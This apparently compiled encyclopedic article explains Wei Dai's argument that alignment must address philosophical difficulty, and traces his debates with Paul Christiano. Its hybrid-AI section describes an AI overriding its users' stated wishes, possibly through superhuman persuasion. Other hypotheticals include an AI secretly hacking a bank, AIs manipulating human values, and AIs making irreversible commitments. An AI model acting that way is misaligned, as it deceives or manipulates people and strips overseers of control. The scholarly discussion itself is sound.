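# Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

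## Why Wei Dai came to see philosophy as an AI safety problem, 2010–2018

Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty is that a good long-term future depends on answering philosophical questions that people do not yet know how to answer, and that every known way for artificial intelligence (AI) to get humanity past this difficulty could easily fail. Dai named the argument in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He is a computer engineer with a background in cryptography and digital currencies, and he has long written about AI safety.

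AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. Researchers disagree about how much that covers. Paul Christiano, whose exchanges with Dai shaped the argument, uses "aligned" only to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps its overseers stay in control, for instance by letting them change its goals or switch it off.

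The other terms come from philosophy. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims and values are, including whether there are moral facts. People who argue about whether it is wrong to eat meat are doing ethics, and they move on to metaethics when they ask whether anything could make an answer true. Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma begins with someone deciding whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean, unsure if the boat is seaworthy or if they could make a living. The standard method is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is economists' term for the total you get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

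Metaphilosophy is philosophers' study of their own discipline. Cath (2011), in *Metaphilosophy*, lists its subject matter as the aims, methods, nature and value of philosophy. Dai has a more practical goal. He wants to know what philosophical reasoning is, and what makes it succeed, in enough detail that someone could write it down as an algorithm. Philosophical competence is the ability of a person, an AI or a whole civilization to reason well about philosophical questions.

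### How an AI that works as intended could still go wrong

Suppose an aligned AI serves a population that wants long and healthy lives. The AI finds that it can scan people's brains and run them as programs in a simulated world where no one ages or falls ill. On one family of theories, a program that carries out the same computation as a brain has the same experiences. On rival theories, consciousness depends on something physical about the brain that a simulation leaves out. The AI and its users accept the computational theory, so everyone moves into the simulation and gives up their biological body. If one of the rival theories is true instead, humanity has died out, and the programs that remain behave like people but experience nothing.

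Nothing in this story would alert anyone to the mistake. The programs report that they feel well, and they would do so even if they felt nothing, because they run the computations that used to produce such reports in brains. The AI did what its users wanted. Corrigibility does not help, because the overseers made the same mistake, and after the move the only overseers left are the programs, which detect nothing to correct. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because if the computational theory is true and a society rejects it, people go on dying of old age when they could have lived.

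Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) opens with a stranger case, from decision theory. If other universes exist, some may have vastly more resources than ours. Someone who wanted as much total good as possible, and did not yet know which universe they would live in, would have agreed to trade influence in a poor universe for influence in a rich one. On some views of rational choice, people should therefore act as if they had made this deal, even though nobody did. An AI that accepted such a view might irrevocably commit to giving up resources here in return for benefits in universes it can never observe. If the view is mistaken, the AI has given up those resources for nothing, and no later observation would reveal the error. Dai acknowledges that there are reasons to reject the deal.

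Dai doubts that researchers can simply find the right decision theory first. In the discussion of his post *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), he points out that no one has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that any proposed definition might itself be flawed. However long people search, they cannot rule out a mistake they have missed. Dai therefore wants AI that can find and repair such flaws in itself, which requires it to be good at philosophy. He guesses that philosophy is the safer starting point because the way humans already do it may be close enough to correct to improve with further use, whereas he thinks the way they make decisions is not.

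### From probability to metaphilosophy

By his own account in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai became interested in science as a child and in the philosophy of science at about 15. At about 20 he took up probability theory, which seemed to explain how science ought to weigh evidence. It left puzzles about copying and forgetting, such as what probability you should give to being the original after someone has copied you. At 25 he moved on to decision theory, which he thought probability rested on, and made some progress but didn't finish that either. By about 35 he was asking where decision theory came from. It seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and he wanted to know what doing philosophy was.

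*Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital money that the Bitcoin white paper later cited, and the August 2009 post that introduced updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent settles on a policy for all the situations it might face instead of revising its beliefs in each one. Dai published the post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where he also published *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* on 27 July 2010.

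The 2010 post begins with Friendly AI, which was then the usual name for an AI that reliably brings about good outcomes. Dai wrote that building one seems to require people either to solve most of the open problems in philosophy or to solve metaphilosophy and program an AI to do the rest, all within decades. He was not optimistic about either, but he thought metaphilosophy looked slightly easier, or at least that fewer people had tried it.

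Dai's first puzzle is why humans can do philosophy. He thinks they have clearly made some progress, and cites the path from having no concept of probability to a developed theory of rational choice. Yet skill at such questions would hardly have helped a forager survive, so evolution would not have selected for it directly. The ability also does not come automatically with intelligence. Dai's example is a machine that maximizes expected utility and starts from the "universal prior", a scheme that assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express. If the scheme is wrong, as Dai suspected, the machine cannot detect the error, however clever it is in other respects. He offers three explanations for the human case: almost all possible minds can do philosophy and the machine is a rare exception; evolution produced the ability as a side effect of something else; or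 humans were lucky. He did not know how to choose among them. The answer matters for AI because, if humans were lucky, there is little reason to expect a newly built mind to share the ability.

Readers questioned the premise. One asked how many new fields philosophy had produced in the last 150 years, and the replies ranged from psychology and decision theory to none. Part of that disagreement is about classification, since people tend to stop calling a subject philosophy once they have a reliable method for it.

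The other puzzle is whether philosophical truths are objective. If the universal prior is wrong, it seems to be wrong for everyone, and a mind that cannot see this is defective. Dai found it much harder to say this about ethical errors, because human morality may depend on details specific to human minds. He could not explain the difference. An AI builder needs an explanation because a capable AI might find objective answers without help, but it has to learn from humans any answers that depend on human minds.

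In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, posted on 17 July 2013, Dai listed what an AI in charge of the future would need. It would need a full solution to moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind, consciousness and metaphysics. It would also need answers in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, so that it would not be stuck making wrong decisions "for eternity". Together these cover nearly all the main areas of philosophy. Dai thought people probably could not solve these problems with high confidence until they had become significantly smarter. He described three ways for AI builders to cope, a list that had grown to five by 2019.

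In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai asked whether even more might be at stake in human choices than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "astronomical waste", the value lost while the resources of the universe go unused. If every mathematically possible universe exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, then some universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain simulations of ours. Humanity's descendants might escape such a simulation, by exploiting a flaw in it or because whoever runs it lets them out, or they might influence a richer universe in some other way. If so, almost all of the value they could affect lies outside the visible universe.

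This reasoning can go wrong in many places. People might never notice the possibility, miscalculate its expected value, or fail to work out how to value the unfamiliar things elsewhere. Experiments cannot correct any of these errors. Dai concluded that an AI's philosophical competence should grow along with its other abilities, so that it can correct its users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them. An AI that only carried out its users' considered wishes would not meet this requirement.

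One worry is that the argument resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Dai was not sure whether the comparison holds, but he replied that he was not recommending any payment, only getting into a position to work out the right action. The argument also relies on Tegmark's proposal and on total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the total amount of well-being, and Dai presents it as the concern of "the total utilitarian in me". He later conceded that "we could just get lucky", since influencing richer universes may turn out to be impossible or not worth the trouble. Even without this argument, the simulation example remains, and everything at stake in it is in this universe.

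### Human safety problems

In December 2018 Dai turned from the AI's reasoning to the people it serves. Dai's phrase "human safety problems" refers to the ways human judgment and values can themselves fail in unfamiliar or manipulated conditions. Much alignment research treats human judgment as the standard an AI should meet. The wiki page *Human safety problem* suggests thinking of the human as "a really badly designed AI".

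In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai compares human values to machine learning models. A model that learned to recognize animals from daytime photographs may do badly at night, often giving wrong answers with full confidence. Researchers call such a change in conditions distributional shift. Models can also be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has built to exploit a model's weaknesses. For instance, changes too slight for the eye to see can make a model label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. He offers this as an analogy and reports no experiments on people.

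His best illustration is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be sentient have accidentally evolved. It is unclear whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first helps if no one will ever resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy. Moral intuition gives little guidance here, because it developed among people who could not be paused or duplicated. Refusing to switch anything off is not a safe default either, because if the creatures do not matter, the player wastes resources that could have done some good. One commenter defended intuition on the grounds that it stops people from following a grand theory that requires killing a whole class of their neighbours. Both points seem right, which leaves people without a guide they can rely on in every case.

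In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai observes that people, unlike the photograph model, can sometimes notice that a situation is new and feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits. He regards philosophy as what people do after they notice their confusion. Philosophy seems able to address almost any kind of question, but it is so slow that unfamiliar conditions remain dangerous for humans.

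AI could create such conditions very quickly. The first of the two neglected problems is that a well-intentioned AI might corrupt human values by accident. Value corruption here means a change in someone's values that they would reject if they could judge it soundly. Dai describes several ways it could happen. People might gain so much power so fast that their moral development cannot keep up. New products, like far stronger versions of today's video games and social media, might be irresistible to some parts of human motivation. An AI might produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments at a user's request.

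Even an attempt to learn what people want could do damage. An AI might draft a million descriptions of a possible life and keep the one that a user likes best. Each reaction depends partly on how good that life would be and partly on some quirk of the user's judgment. The more drafts the AI tries, the more likely it is that the winning draft won because of a quirk, so the AI is in effect searching for adversarial examples.

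Dai acknowledges that some of this would happen without AI, but he expects AI to speed up risky technologies more than the understanding of how to handle them. He suspects that several approaches to alignment make the imbalance worse, because they work best on problems whose answers, like mathematical proofs, a person can check in a limited number of steps. Answers to philosophical problems may not be checkable this way, since a new counterargument can always reopen the dispute.

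The other neglected problem is deliberate manipulation. When many AIs serve different owners, each owner has an incentive to shift other people's values for the owner's benefit. Dai argues that attack is easier than defence. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values or started to act in the attacker's interest, so an AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop a person's moral development. People with complicated values and real doubts are at a further disadvantage, because an AI with a simple goal can protect and spread that goal more easily.

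### The hybrid approach

Dai published his own proposal the same month in a short post called *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. It relies on idealized humans, meaning people in conditions that protect their judgment. One version is a whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, living with others in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. Nothing forces these people into situations their values cannot handle, and no outside power can reach them. An AI's final goal could be whatever they would conclude after long reflection.

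An early AI would lack the computing power to run the emulations, so Dai proposes keeping the final goal and adding a hint that, for the time being, learning from actual humans is a good way to serve it. At first the AI would behave much like any other system that learns from people, but it would act differently if those people's values became corrupted. An AI that had taken their approval as its final goal would go along with the corrupted values. The hybrid AI, once it was powerful enough, could stop relying on those people and work out the idealized humans' conclusions directly. Dai later suggested that it might even undo the corruption, through superhuman persuasion or some other method. That would mean overriding what its users say they want at the time, so the approach gives up some of the control that corrigible AI is meant to preserve.

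One commenter would often trust real people in a difficult situation over idealized people reasoning about it from a safe distance. Another replied that idealized humans can choose to undergo any experience they think would improve their views. Other difficulties are harder to answer. Vladimir Slepnev noted that idealized humans might conclude that they are living in a simulation and change their behaviour accordingly. Dai added that they might favour themselves over the real people whose future they are deciding. He also expects that any corruption that sets in before an AI adopts the hybrid design will probably be permanent, so he wanted work on the design to start early.

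## The exchanges with Paul Christiano over what alignment must include

Dai and Paul Christiano had been debating these questions for at least two years before the posts of December 2018. Christiano was developing a way to train AI systems that stay aligned as they grow more capable, and he accepted that such systems could still make philosophical mistakes. He and Dai disagreed about how harmful the mistakes would be, how soon people need to deal with them, how uneven AI's abilities would be, and whether "alignment" should include any of this.

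### Which activities AI speeds up first

An early exchange took place in September 2016, in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016). The post described a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI infers what a person wants from what they do. The same behaviour can fit more than one explanation. In one commenter's example, people who eat apples may like them, or may dislike them and be acting irrationally, and watching them cannot settle which. An AI would also face questions that people have not answered for themselves, such as how to weigh what they say they want against what they choose. Armstrong concluded that the AI would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what that means.

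Dai complained that few researchers outside a small circle acknowledged this part of the problem. A commenter who had worked on the method replied that most people in the field expect AI assistants to help with moral philosophy as they help with everything else, and do not treat it as a special case.

Dai disagreed, and expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities to benefit from computers. In the past, he wrote, the activities that gained most or earliest were the ones people understood best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, finding proofs and playing chess. But people don't understand what they are doing when they try to work out their values, and they don't know how to recognize a correct answer. Developers would therefore be building powerful systems around users who don't know what they value or, worse, are confident and mistaken about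 it. Dai's prediction can now be tested against AI's later record in mathematics and philosophy.

Christiano made three replies, some more firmly than others. He disagreed with the older view that people must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before they build AI, because the AI will fix the answers for good. He thought they could leave these questions open, though he allowed that ignorance might lead to bad decisions in the meantime, for instance about how to bargain or how much risk of extinction to accept for speed.

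Christiano also guessed that philosophical error would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", meaning about a hundred years of thinking and experience, which could take much less calendar time if fast AI does the thinking. He called this view tentative. He suspected that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed things up, but he was not sure of that either. He said that changing his mind on these points might make him keener on metaphilosophy research.

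Christiano was much more confident that metaphilosophy and "AI control", his name at the time for the alignment problem, are separate problems. He thought worries about metaphilosophy should not discourage him from pursuing his approach to AI control.

Dai largely accepted this last point. He had been worried about researchers who believed that people have well-defined values and merely fall short of them in predictable ways, or who gave policymakers that impression by leaving out the harder questions. Christiano knew about those questions, so Dai did not want to discourage him, and he could not name another approach that would be a better use of Christiano's time. He added that they might still disagree about how much good Christiano's approach would do.

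Christiano's point about leaving answers open does not rebut Dai's prediction. Even if a society can in principle postpone a question, it can still need the answer before its philosophers are ready if technology keeps creating choices that depend on the answer.

### What "aligned" leaves out

In April 2018 Christiano defined an AI as "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. This narrow sense, usually called intent alignment, covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or fail to see that a side effect is bad, and still be aligned.

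Christiano's example is an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. In Christiano's sense, the AI is trying to do what the operator wants, because its aim is "whatever the operator wants", even though it is wrong about what that is. In another sense it is not, because the operator does not want apples. By Christiano's definition, learning that the operator prefers oranges would make the AI a better assistant but no more aligned.

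The difference matters more when the mistake is a moral one. Dai asked about an AI that he tells to make some money, and that hacks into his bank without leaving a trace because it does not know he would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that would be easy to avoid. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the theft because it knew Dai would otherwise stop it. Dai acknowledged that he had misread Christiano, since he had been using "corrigible" to include a fairly good understanding of the user. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or had a training method they believed would produce it.

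Part of the disagreement was only about usage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that helped popularize the term "AI alignment", had published a much broader definition than Christiano's, covering everything needed for very capable AI to produce good outcomes. Christiano objected that this was too broad, because knowing enough physics to avoid a disastrous experiment would count as alignment research. Dai replied that people who had learned the term from MIRI would misunderstand Christiano. If they heard that someone was optimistic about work on alignment, they would greatly overestimate how many problems that person expected it to solve.

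Dai also felt that using the narrow definition committed him to Christiano's priorities, because it moved problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence". Christiano had written that the problems he left out were much less urgent, but he withdrew the remark, saying that nobody should settle research priorities by definition and that it was not obvious that alignment mattered more. By the end both were willing to use "beneficial AI" for the broad goal and "alignment" for the narrow one, if other people would do the same. That would have ended their argument about the word but not their other disagreements.

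### Seven mistakes a well-meaning AI might make

To find out where other people drew the line, Christiano put a list of cases to Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger had suggested that if developers get alignment right, a moral error of theirs should not automatically lead to catastrophe. In each of Christiano's cases the AI means well and the result is bad:

- It misses a chance for acausal trade, a bargain between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices, and the chance disappears once the AI becomes too powerful.
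- It cannot work out how to merge its goals with a competitor's, cautiously refuses to try, and loses out to less cautious rivals.
- It knows that it is unsure how to make such a merger, but competition pushes it into a binding agreement that its users would eventually regret.
- It overlooks a surprising argument that development should go as fast as possible, and half the value of the universe is lost.
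- It does not understand consciousness, and under competitive pressure it runs simulations that turn out to suffer.
- It accepts a risk of extinction, in defence of its users' values, that they would reject on reflection.
- It gives in to someone who threatens to blow up the world, when it should have refused.

Christiano did not count any of these as an alignment problem. He argued that people will face them whether or not they build AI, and that the techniques for solving them are probably unrelated to those for building an AI that won't kill everyone.

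In the case of the binding agreement, Alice and Bob each have an AI that manages their resources, and the two AIs are competing. Fighting would waste much of those resources, so both sides would gain if the AIs agreed to pursue one set of goals that combined Alice's and Bob's. To write the agreement, Alice's AI has to state how much of one good thing she would give up for another, which might include how many short, happy lives are worth one very long life. Alice has never thought about this. Her AI knows it is guessing, but it signs because Bob's AI is about to sign with someone else. After thinking about the question for several years, Alice decides that the guess was badly wrong, but the agreement is permanent and both AIs now work to uphold it.

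In the simulation case, Alice's AI can predict its rivals better by simulating people in more detail. With enough detail, the simulated people might have experiences. The AI is as unsure about this as human philosophers are, and it puts a reasonable probability on their being able to suffer. But its competitors are running similar simulations, and Alice will lose most of what she owns if it holds back, so it runs billions of them. If people later work out that the simulations did suffer, they can switch them off but cannot undo the suffering.

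Christiano thought that an AI could handle most of the list without being a good philosopher. It would need a lot of sophistication to work out which binding agreements are good, but very little to see that an agreement limiting everything it will ever do is a serious step and consult its users before making it. He thought acausal trade might be an exception, because the AI might not see that it was about to lose anything.

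This is a good answer to the cases in which the AI blunders without noticing. It helps less with the agreement and the simulations, because in Christiano's description the AI already knows that it is uncertain and goes ahead because of competition. If it consults Alice, she faces the same question under the same pressure, and she may know no more than it does. More time would help, or an understanding among the competitors to hold off on signing the agreement or running the simulations.

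Dai also doubted that an AI could recognize a momentous choice so easily. Later in 2018 he raised this with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who expected a well-motivated AI to avoid drastic, irreversible actions until people understood their values. Dai argued that whether an action is drastic depends on what one values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might want every resource used to stop life from spreading into space, and would see almost any other use as an irreversible loss. An AI that is very unsure what its users value would have to treat nearly every action as momentous. Alex Turner, who was working on ways to limit an AI's side effects, replied that an AI might not need to know people's values to avoid drastic actions. His experiments suggested that penalizing an AI for changing its ability to achieve even randomly chosen goals was enough to keep its effects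 small.

Alex Zhu, who took part in the April discussion, thought all seven cases would go wrong by default. In his view, an AI that is trying to do the right thing will probably cause a catastrophe if it isn't good enough at working out what is right, even if it is corrigible. His argument rested on a condition he called high-impact calibration, which requires that whenever the person the AI serves would regard an action as high-impact, the AI also classifies it as high-impact with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Even a small ε can be too large, because an AI that misses one such action in a thousand, and considers a million of them, will let about a thousand through without asking anyone.

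Zhu doubted that training could make ε small enough. The AI would have to apply what it learned from examples to situations nobody had anticipated, and he thought it would do this as people do only if it represented the world much as they do. Christiano expected well-intentioned catastrophes to be rare. The ones he could picture were more like starting a nuclear war by accident, which humanlike concepts would not especially help to prevent. He thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others", since the machine learning systems of 2018 could already guess fairly well which actions a person would call catastrophic.

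Dai asked why such an AI was implausible. Christiano's method, iterated amplification, starts with a person who can call on copies of an AI assistant. The person breaks a hard task into easier ones, the copies do those, and the person combines the results. Developers train a new assistant to match what the whole team produced, then repeat the process with it. In the version Dai was criticizing, each person sees only a small piece of the task, so that no input can manipulate them. Nobody knew whether people working this way could solve every kind of problem, or whether some kinds would need far more rounds than others. The training step might also have weak areas, and a weakness in either step would carry over to the finished AI.

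Dai's favourite example was translation. A skilled translator relies on knowledge that they cannot put into words and can use only when they read a whole sentence. If the method cuts the sentence into phrases, that knowledge is lost, and the system may have to work out linguistics to replace it. An ordinary neural network can learn translation from pairs of sentences without any linguistics. Dai suspected that understanding what a user values also relies on this kind of knowledge, so the method might produce a system that was good at engineering but poor at interpreting its users.

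Christiano conceded part of this. He wrote that his method aimed only at intent alignment and might lead to a world where moral progress falls behind other progress because nobody can automate it. He hoped for an AI that could discuss this danger sensibly with its users and act with its own limits in mind. Dai pointed out that the AI or its users would need some philosophical competence just to recognize those limits. Christiano agreed that noticing one's own errors may be hard, but saw no reason to expect the AI to be systematically overconfident. None of them could test these claims in 2018, because no AI built by this method came close to human ability.

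### How much bad deliberation could cost

Late in 2018 the argument moved to the users' own values, the subject of Dai's work on human safety problems. Christiano framed the issue as one of preferences, since society's values will change over time and people care how they change. Dai objected that this assumes there are no moral facts. Mathematicians, he argued, want to end up with true beliefs and do not merely have preferences about how their beliefs will develop.

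Dai gave the example of a user who tells an AI, "I want to try to figure out my true/normative values by doing X." If there are no moral facts, Dai argued, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to do X. If there are, it might foresee that X leads to the wrong answer and warn the user. Christiano replied that he had never meant "want" so narrowly. Whether or not there are moral facts, he said, an AI would be making a mistake if it failed to mention something that would completely change the user's mind. He also thought that moral facts would make the task easier, since people could correct their errors against something fixed. His reply removes most of the practical difference between the two cases, but it requires an AI with the philosophical competence to tell which considerations would change a person's mind.

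By 2021 Christiano had included Dai's concern in his own account of the purpose of AI safety. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano, 2021) presents intent alignment as one step towards letting people work out what they want without interference from the struggle for money and power. Rivals could stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one side an advantage. Christiano's alternative is for people to hand the competition over to aligned AIs, which protect them and build up resources in the meantime. When people have decided what they want, they tell the AIs how to use those resources.

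Persuasion does not fit this plan well, because rivals can manipulate people through the same conversations that help them think. Christiano credited Dai with inspiring much of his discussion of this problem and wrote that he did not think intent alignment solves it.

In the comments, Dai asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly, for instance by falling for a harmful idea and then telling their AIs to make it permanent. His answer was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed that people would lose about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He attributed the first 10% mainly to the ability to lock in a bad view, so he favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. He rated bad deliberation as about as important a problem as alignment, and guessed that it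 received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

Dai's figure was higher because he was pessimistic about how people think when nothing forces them to think well. He argued that today's standards of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely through conquest and imitation of richer societies. Without that pressure, those standards might drift as clothing fashions do, because people also adopt beliefs to show which group they belong to. He saw this happening already. Several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen, and one of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine.

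Christiano saw little evidence that such decline would be both widespread and permanent. Dai replied that he was not claiming direct evidence of permanence, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future, and asked what would make people "snap out of" their bad ideas. His examples show that capable people can adopt bad beliefs and resist correction for months, but they give little evidence about what would happen over centuries to people with far better tools and no need to compete. Neither man's percentage is therefore much more than a guess. Dai allowed that if people learned to establish and enforce good norms of discussion, including a workable definition of manipulation, then perhaps nobody would have to solve metaphilosophy as a technical problem.

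In December 2021 Daniel Filan interviewed Christiano for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Christiano estimated that misalignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, already allowing for the chance that people solve the problem. Filan asked whether AI posed other existential risks. Christiano said that, among those tied to the early transition to advanced AI, he was most scared that humanity's long process of working out what it wants might go wrong. He said AI will change how people talk to each other and think about their values, and before long it may do most of the thinking. If worlds with and without AI would reach different views of what is good, he would not know which to trust. A society that took the wrong path would be content with the result, and there would be nobody outside it to point out the mistake and let it try again.

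## The argument of February 2019 and the first objections

In January 2019 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, attended a conference where people gave surprisingly varied reasons for worrying about AI. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. Dai commented that he had been making another argument since the early days, apparently without much success, as it was not on the list. On 10 February he reposted the comment under its own title so people could refer to it.

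The post takes about two minutes to read. Dai assumes that everything else about the AI goes well, and then argues roughly as follows:

1. A good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard to answer.
2. People have thought of five ways for AI to turn out well despite this difficulty.
3. Something could easily go wrong with each of them, because human judgment is fragile, AI developers compete, and people find it hard to coordinate.
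4. A good outcome is therefore harder to reach than it seems, even if people solve the other problems of AI safety.

Dai compares a good outcome to a target and concludes that the target is "even smaller than it might otherwise appear". He does not say how small. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which he covers in one sentence of the post. He gives most of his reasons for it in other writing.

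### Five routes to a good outcome

Dai had described three of the routes in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*. Other people suggested the last two, which made him slightly more optimistic.

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI. The answers have to be right, and they have to cover every question the AI will ever face. Philosophers have worked on some of these questions for centuries without settling them. Dai could foresee a few that an AI would meet, such as how to reason about agents that can be copied, but he could not be sure what he had missed.
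2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that in. They would have to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and the AI could then work out answers for itself. In 2013 Dai thought this might be the most promising route, though he saw no clear hint of how to begin.
3. The AI learns philosophy from humans, or consults simulated humans. Its builders would not need a theory of philosophy, but they would have trouble testing something they do not understand. An AI that relies on simulations may also need superhuman power before it can run them, and it would have to avoid causing a disaster in the meantime.
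4. Everyone stops technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonizes space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI. All the major powers would have to agree to stop and then keep to the agreement. The people doing the thinking would also have to stay sane and free of manipulation for all that time.
5. People build corrigible AI, and some users care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs would have to keep them safe and secure them a "fair share" of the universe until they find the answers. Enough users would have to care, and philosophical ignorance must not cause a disaster before then. Dai wrote about human safety problems partly to show how hard it would be to keep people safe in this way. A commenter called Gurkenglas added that if everyone decides how to use their own share, everyone might be horrified by what someone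 else does with theirs.

The pause in the fourth route is usually called the long reflection. Dai was not sure who first suggested it, but he thought he had got the idea from *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), an interview with the philosopher by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making serious moral errors, as earlier generations did. He suggests it could be worth spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before humanity spreads to the stars and takes its errors along. Dai thought people would probably need at least a century, and he saw little strategic difference between that and a million years.

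The philosopher Toby Ord later proposed a similar period of collective planning in his book *The Precipice*. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has said he did not intend it as an exact proposal. A looser version is easier to defend, but it does not specify who would enforce the pause, and Dai expects coordination to be one of the main difficulties.

### Why it is hard to copy a philosopher

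On the same day Dai published *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which explains why he expects trouble both with programming metaphilosophy into AI and with having AI learn philosophy from people. In one description of philosophy, he contrasts it with mathematics, where a proof settles a debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing gaps. In philosophy someone can always come up with a new counterargument, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question.

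One commenter gave the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which by the commenter's account stood for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. In a well-known case of this kind, you look at a clock that reads three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you had a good reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that you knew the time. A year before Gettier's paper, a philosopher could easily have thought that the question was settled.

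Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem by writing down an answer and stopping. Schmidhuber's machine can change its answer and may run forever. It solves a problem if it changes its answer a finite number of times and ends up with the correct one.

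No ordinary Turing machine can determine for every computer program whether it will ever finish running, but Schmidhuber's machine can. It writes "no", starts running the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. But while the answer is "no", you cannot tell whether it is final.

Dai thinks that in philosophy people keep changing their minds as new arguments appear, and that even if they are getting closer to the truth, they have no way to know when they have reached it.

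If you depended on such a machine, you would want to find out how it works and build more. In philosophy, this means solving metaphilosophy. If you could not, you would protect the machine you had. For philosophy, that could mean stopping technological progress, or basing an AI's goals on simulated humans in a safe environment. You could also train a machine learning model to imitate the machine's behaviour. But the machine may have an internal state you can't observe, and unless you know how it works, you can't be sure the imitation will reach the same answers. In the example, a model that always wrote "no" would seem perfect until the first program finished.

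Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and the arguments they encounter change a hidden state in their minds that affects how they propose and evaluate arguments from then on.

Dai thinks developers could perhaps capture the evaluation by training a model to judge arguments as philosophers do, and then search for the arguments it rates highest. He allows that this might work well. But he thinks there is too little data to teach a model how philosophers come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. He does not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out those two parts would be safe, especially in the long run.

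If someone had trained such a model on philosophers' judgments the year before Gettier's paper, it would have learned to rate highly the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher who then read the paper would reject the theory and also test later theories differently, for instance by checking whether they count a lucky guess as knowledge. The model would keep applying the old standards. A search for the arguments it rates highest would also tend to find arguments that exploit its mistakes.

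Dai wrote this before language models could produce fluent arguments on almost any subject. That ability weakens his point about proposing ideas, but it weakens his point about the hidden state less, because a model can learn to write like philosophers without revising its conclusions for the reasons they would.

A commenter suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning. Researchers would check them against each other and human reasoning not used to build them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on answers that most of them rated acceptable. Dai thought this could work but was much riskier than understanding philosophy properly or giving a group of good thinkers a safe place to work without time pressure. The models might all fail on a class of undiscovered problems, which nobody would know to test for.

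Another commenter doubted that anyone could solve metaphilosophy before making much more progress on ordinary philosophical problems, because automating a task, such as walking, is usually harder than doing it. Dai replied that humans can already do philosophy, only very slowly, so they have already taken the equivalent of the first steps. He also thought a general method might be easier to find than the answer to a particular hard question. For example, a programmer who gives an AI a good decision theory can have it solve decision problems that the programmer does not understand.

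But Dai did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before AI reached human level. He described work on it as having a small chance of a large benefit. Even a failed attempt would help show that the problem is hard, and he thought people would need such evidence before they accepted a sacrifice as large as stopping technological progress. However, he did not expect the evidence to be very persuasive.

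### How five unlikely routes add up

Even if each route will probably fail, it may still be likely that at least one works. Dai gives no figures of his own, but suppose for illustration that each of the five routes has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

Dai therefore needs causes that would make several routes fail together, or a reason why people cannot try them all, to reach a pessimistic conclusion. Suppose there is a 60% chance that competition between AI developers will be fierce enough to make every route fail. Otherwise, each route has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 39%. If people can try only one route, their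 chance of success is 20%.

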